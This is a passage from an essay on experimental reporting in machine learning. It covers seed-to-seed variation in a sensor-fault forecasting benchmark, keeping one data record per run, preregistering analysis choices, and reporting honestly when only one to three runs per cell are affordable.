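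Goudarzi and colleagues handled one failure well. When they repeated the experiment by training all of each model's weights, Mistral did not converge. They excluded it from the average gain of 11.1 points but reported its result, so readers can calculate that the average with Mistral included is 9.0.

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to make forecasting models less sensitive to faulty sensors, on five architectures and four datasets. Their main measure, degradation, is the error under the most damaging type of fault divided by the error on clean data. They list 34 pairs of method and architecture per dataset instead of 35, and explain that they didn't add RevIN, a normalisation method, to PatchTST because that architecture already normalises its inputs in a similar way.

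The main results table uses one seed, but an appendix gives results for every pair with three. The appendix shows that PatchTST's degradation on Beijing air-quality data varied by seed, at 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. It also changes the conclusion about fault augmentation, which is training on artificially corrupted data. The average effect on that dataset was −0.039, −0.218 and +0.009 across the three seeds, where negative values are improvements. Without PatchTST, the average was between −0.018 and −0.033 for all three seeds.

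Readers can calculate hurt rates that the paper doesn't report. On the Beijing data, fault augmentation increased degradation in 3 of 15 comparisons. RevIN was harmful on average for every dataset and seed, but on the Beijing data it helped one architecture, ModernTCN, all three times.

The spread between seeds is harder to interpret, because the hyperparameter search was also repeated with each new seed. For PatchTST on the Beijing data, the search with the second seed chose a wider network and a higher learning rate than the other two searches. Windmann and colleagues examined 14 settings that had done almost equally well in that search. The four with this width and learning rate had an average degradation of 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. Much of the apparent seed effect may therefore come from which settings the search picked. Windmann and colleagues point out that the paper's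 intervals don't include this variation, because the resampling covers test data or architectures but not training runs.

### One record per run

The results table is enough for readers who want to give the three architectures different weights. They need individual runs to change anything else, such as the weight of each dataset, the margin for a tie or the treatment of diverged runs. A data file with one row per run allows all of this:

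| Columns | Use |
|---|---|
| Run number, pair number | Match each run with its baseline |
| Architecture, family | Choose weights and groupings |
| Experiment group, dataset, training recipe | Separate main runs from sweeps and reweight datasets |
| Method or baseline, method settings | Identify what changed |
| Seeds for weights, data order and data split | Check which runs share randomness |
| Status (finished, diverged, crashed, excluded, never started), reason, retries | Recount under other rules |
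| Validation score, test score, number of test items | Apply another tie margin and check for selection |
| Hardware, software versions, code version | Look for effects of the setup |

Published formats contain most of these columns. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual situations in reinforcement learning, links every number in its results tables to one record, identified by details such as the method, seed and software versions. *RoboSeed* (2026), a proposed protocol for evaluating robot models, includes retries and exclusion rules so that readers can check the denominators.

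A team should create the file before training starts, with a row for every planned run. Otherwise a run that never starts will be missing from the file. In Nguyen's experiment, eight of the 24 interrupted jobs left no result row, and readers know about them only because the paper counts them separately.

The file is usually small. The model study's 2,100 rows would take up less than a megabyte, and anyone could recalculate its tables without a GPU. The released records of *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of language model leaderboards, let readers recalculate every number in about ten seconds. Teams that can't release their models or prompts can often still release their results. Nguyen withheld the prompts and agents because a competition was still running, but published the outcome of every run.

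### What to decide before the first run

Before training starts, the team should write down, with a date, each choice that it might otherwise make to suit its results:

- the claim and its unit of analysis;
- the weights, and which variants count as one architecture;
- the main metric and the margin for a tie;
- the number of seeds, how to choose them and when to add more;
- what counts as a diverged run, and which faults justify a rerun or an exclusion.

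Some recent studies have registered such plans publicly. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of conflicts between Chinese laws, committed to using 18 seeds, adding none later, and treating the seed as the unit of analysis. It notes that registration is still uncommon in language-processing research. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, used a plan file that also fixed how to draw the seeds, so that researchers could not keep only the favourable ones.

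*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of reusing training data, registered a rule for adding seeds instead of a fixed number. Its main result was first read at three seeds, and the rule then raised the number to eight. The paper discloses this and a later look at the data, when 106 of the 144 runs had finished, so readers can judge whether the early looks might have affected the conclusions.

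A study with a plan can still include exploratory experiments. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) registered four tests, along with rules for failed runs, additional seeds and amendments. After the planned analysis, its author filed a separate plan for exploratory experiments, and the paper reports the planned and exploratory results separately. A small team can get much of the benefit of registration by saving a dated plan in its code repository, which takes a few minutes, though this is weaker evidence than a public registration.

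### A version for one to three runs per cell

A team with little compute can still publish the run table, the weights and the data file, since none of them requires extra training. If it has only two or three runs, it should list every score in the results table instead of a standard deviation, which would be very imprecise with so few runs. If it has one run, it should leave out the spread over seeds and label each difference as a single comparison.

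A few extra runs are usually best used for second seeds in many cells, as in Sengupta's study. Repeating a single cell is easier but gives less information. *TinyCast* (2026), which presents a small forecasting model, uses three seeds for its final recipe and states that every other comparison is a single run. The three scores on the main error measure differ by at most 0.0009, which gives readers a rough scale for judging differences in the single-run comparisons.

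When σ is estimated from only three runs, the difference between two single runs must be 6.1σ to be significant, compared with 2.8σ when σ is known. Three successful runs also provide little evidence about rare failures. By the method Choi and colleagues use, five runs without a failure are compatible, at 90% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 37%, and for three runs, the limit is 54%.

Repeating only the experiments that need the least compute can also help. Windmann and colleagues used about 1,340 GPU-hours for their two additional seeds. The Beijing data accounted for only 18 of the 624 hours of training with the first seed, so repeating the experiments on that dataset twice would have taken roughly 35 hours and revealed PatchTST's instability. But such repeats can't show how much results vary on every other dataset, because the second-largest variation between seeds was on wind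 turbine data, with a different architecture.

A study with one run per cell could report: "With one seed per cell, the method scored higher than the baseline in 41 of 60 cells. These runs do not show in which of the other 19 cells it would score lower again with a new seed."
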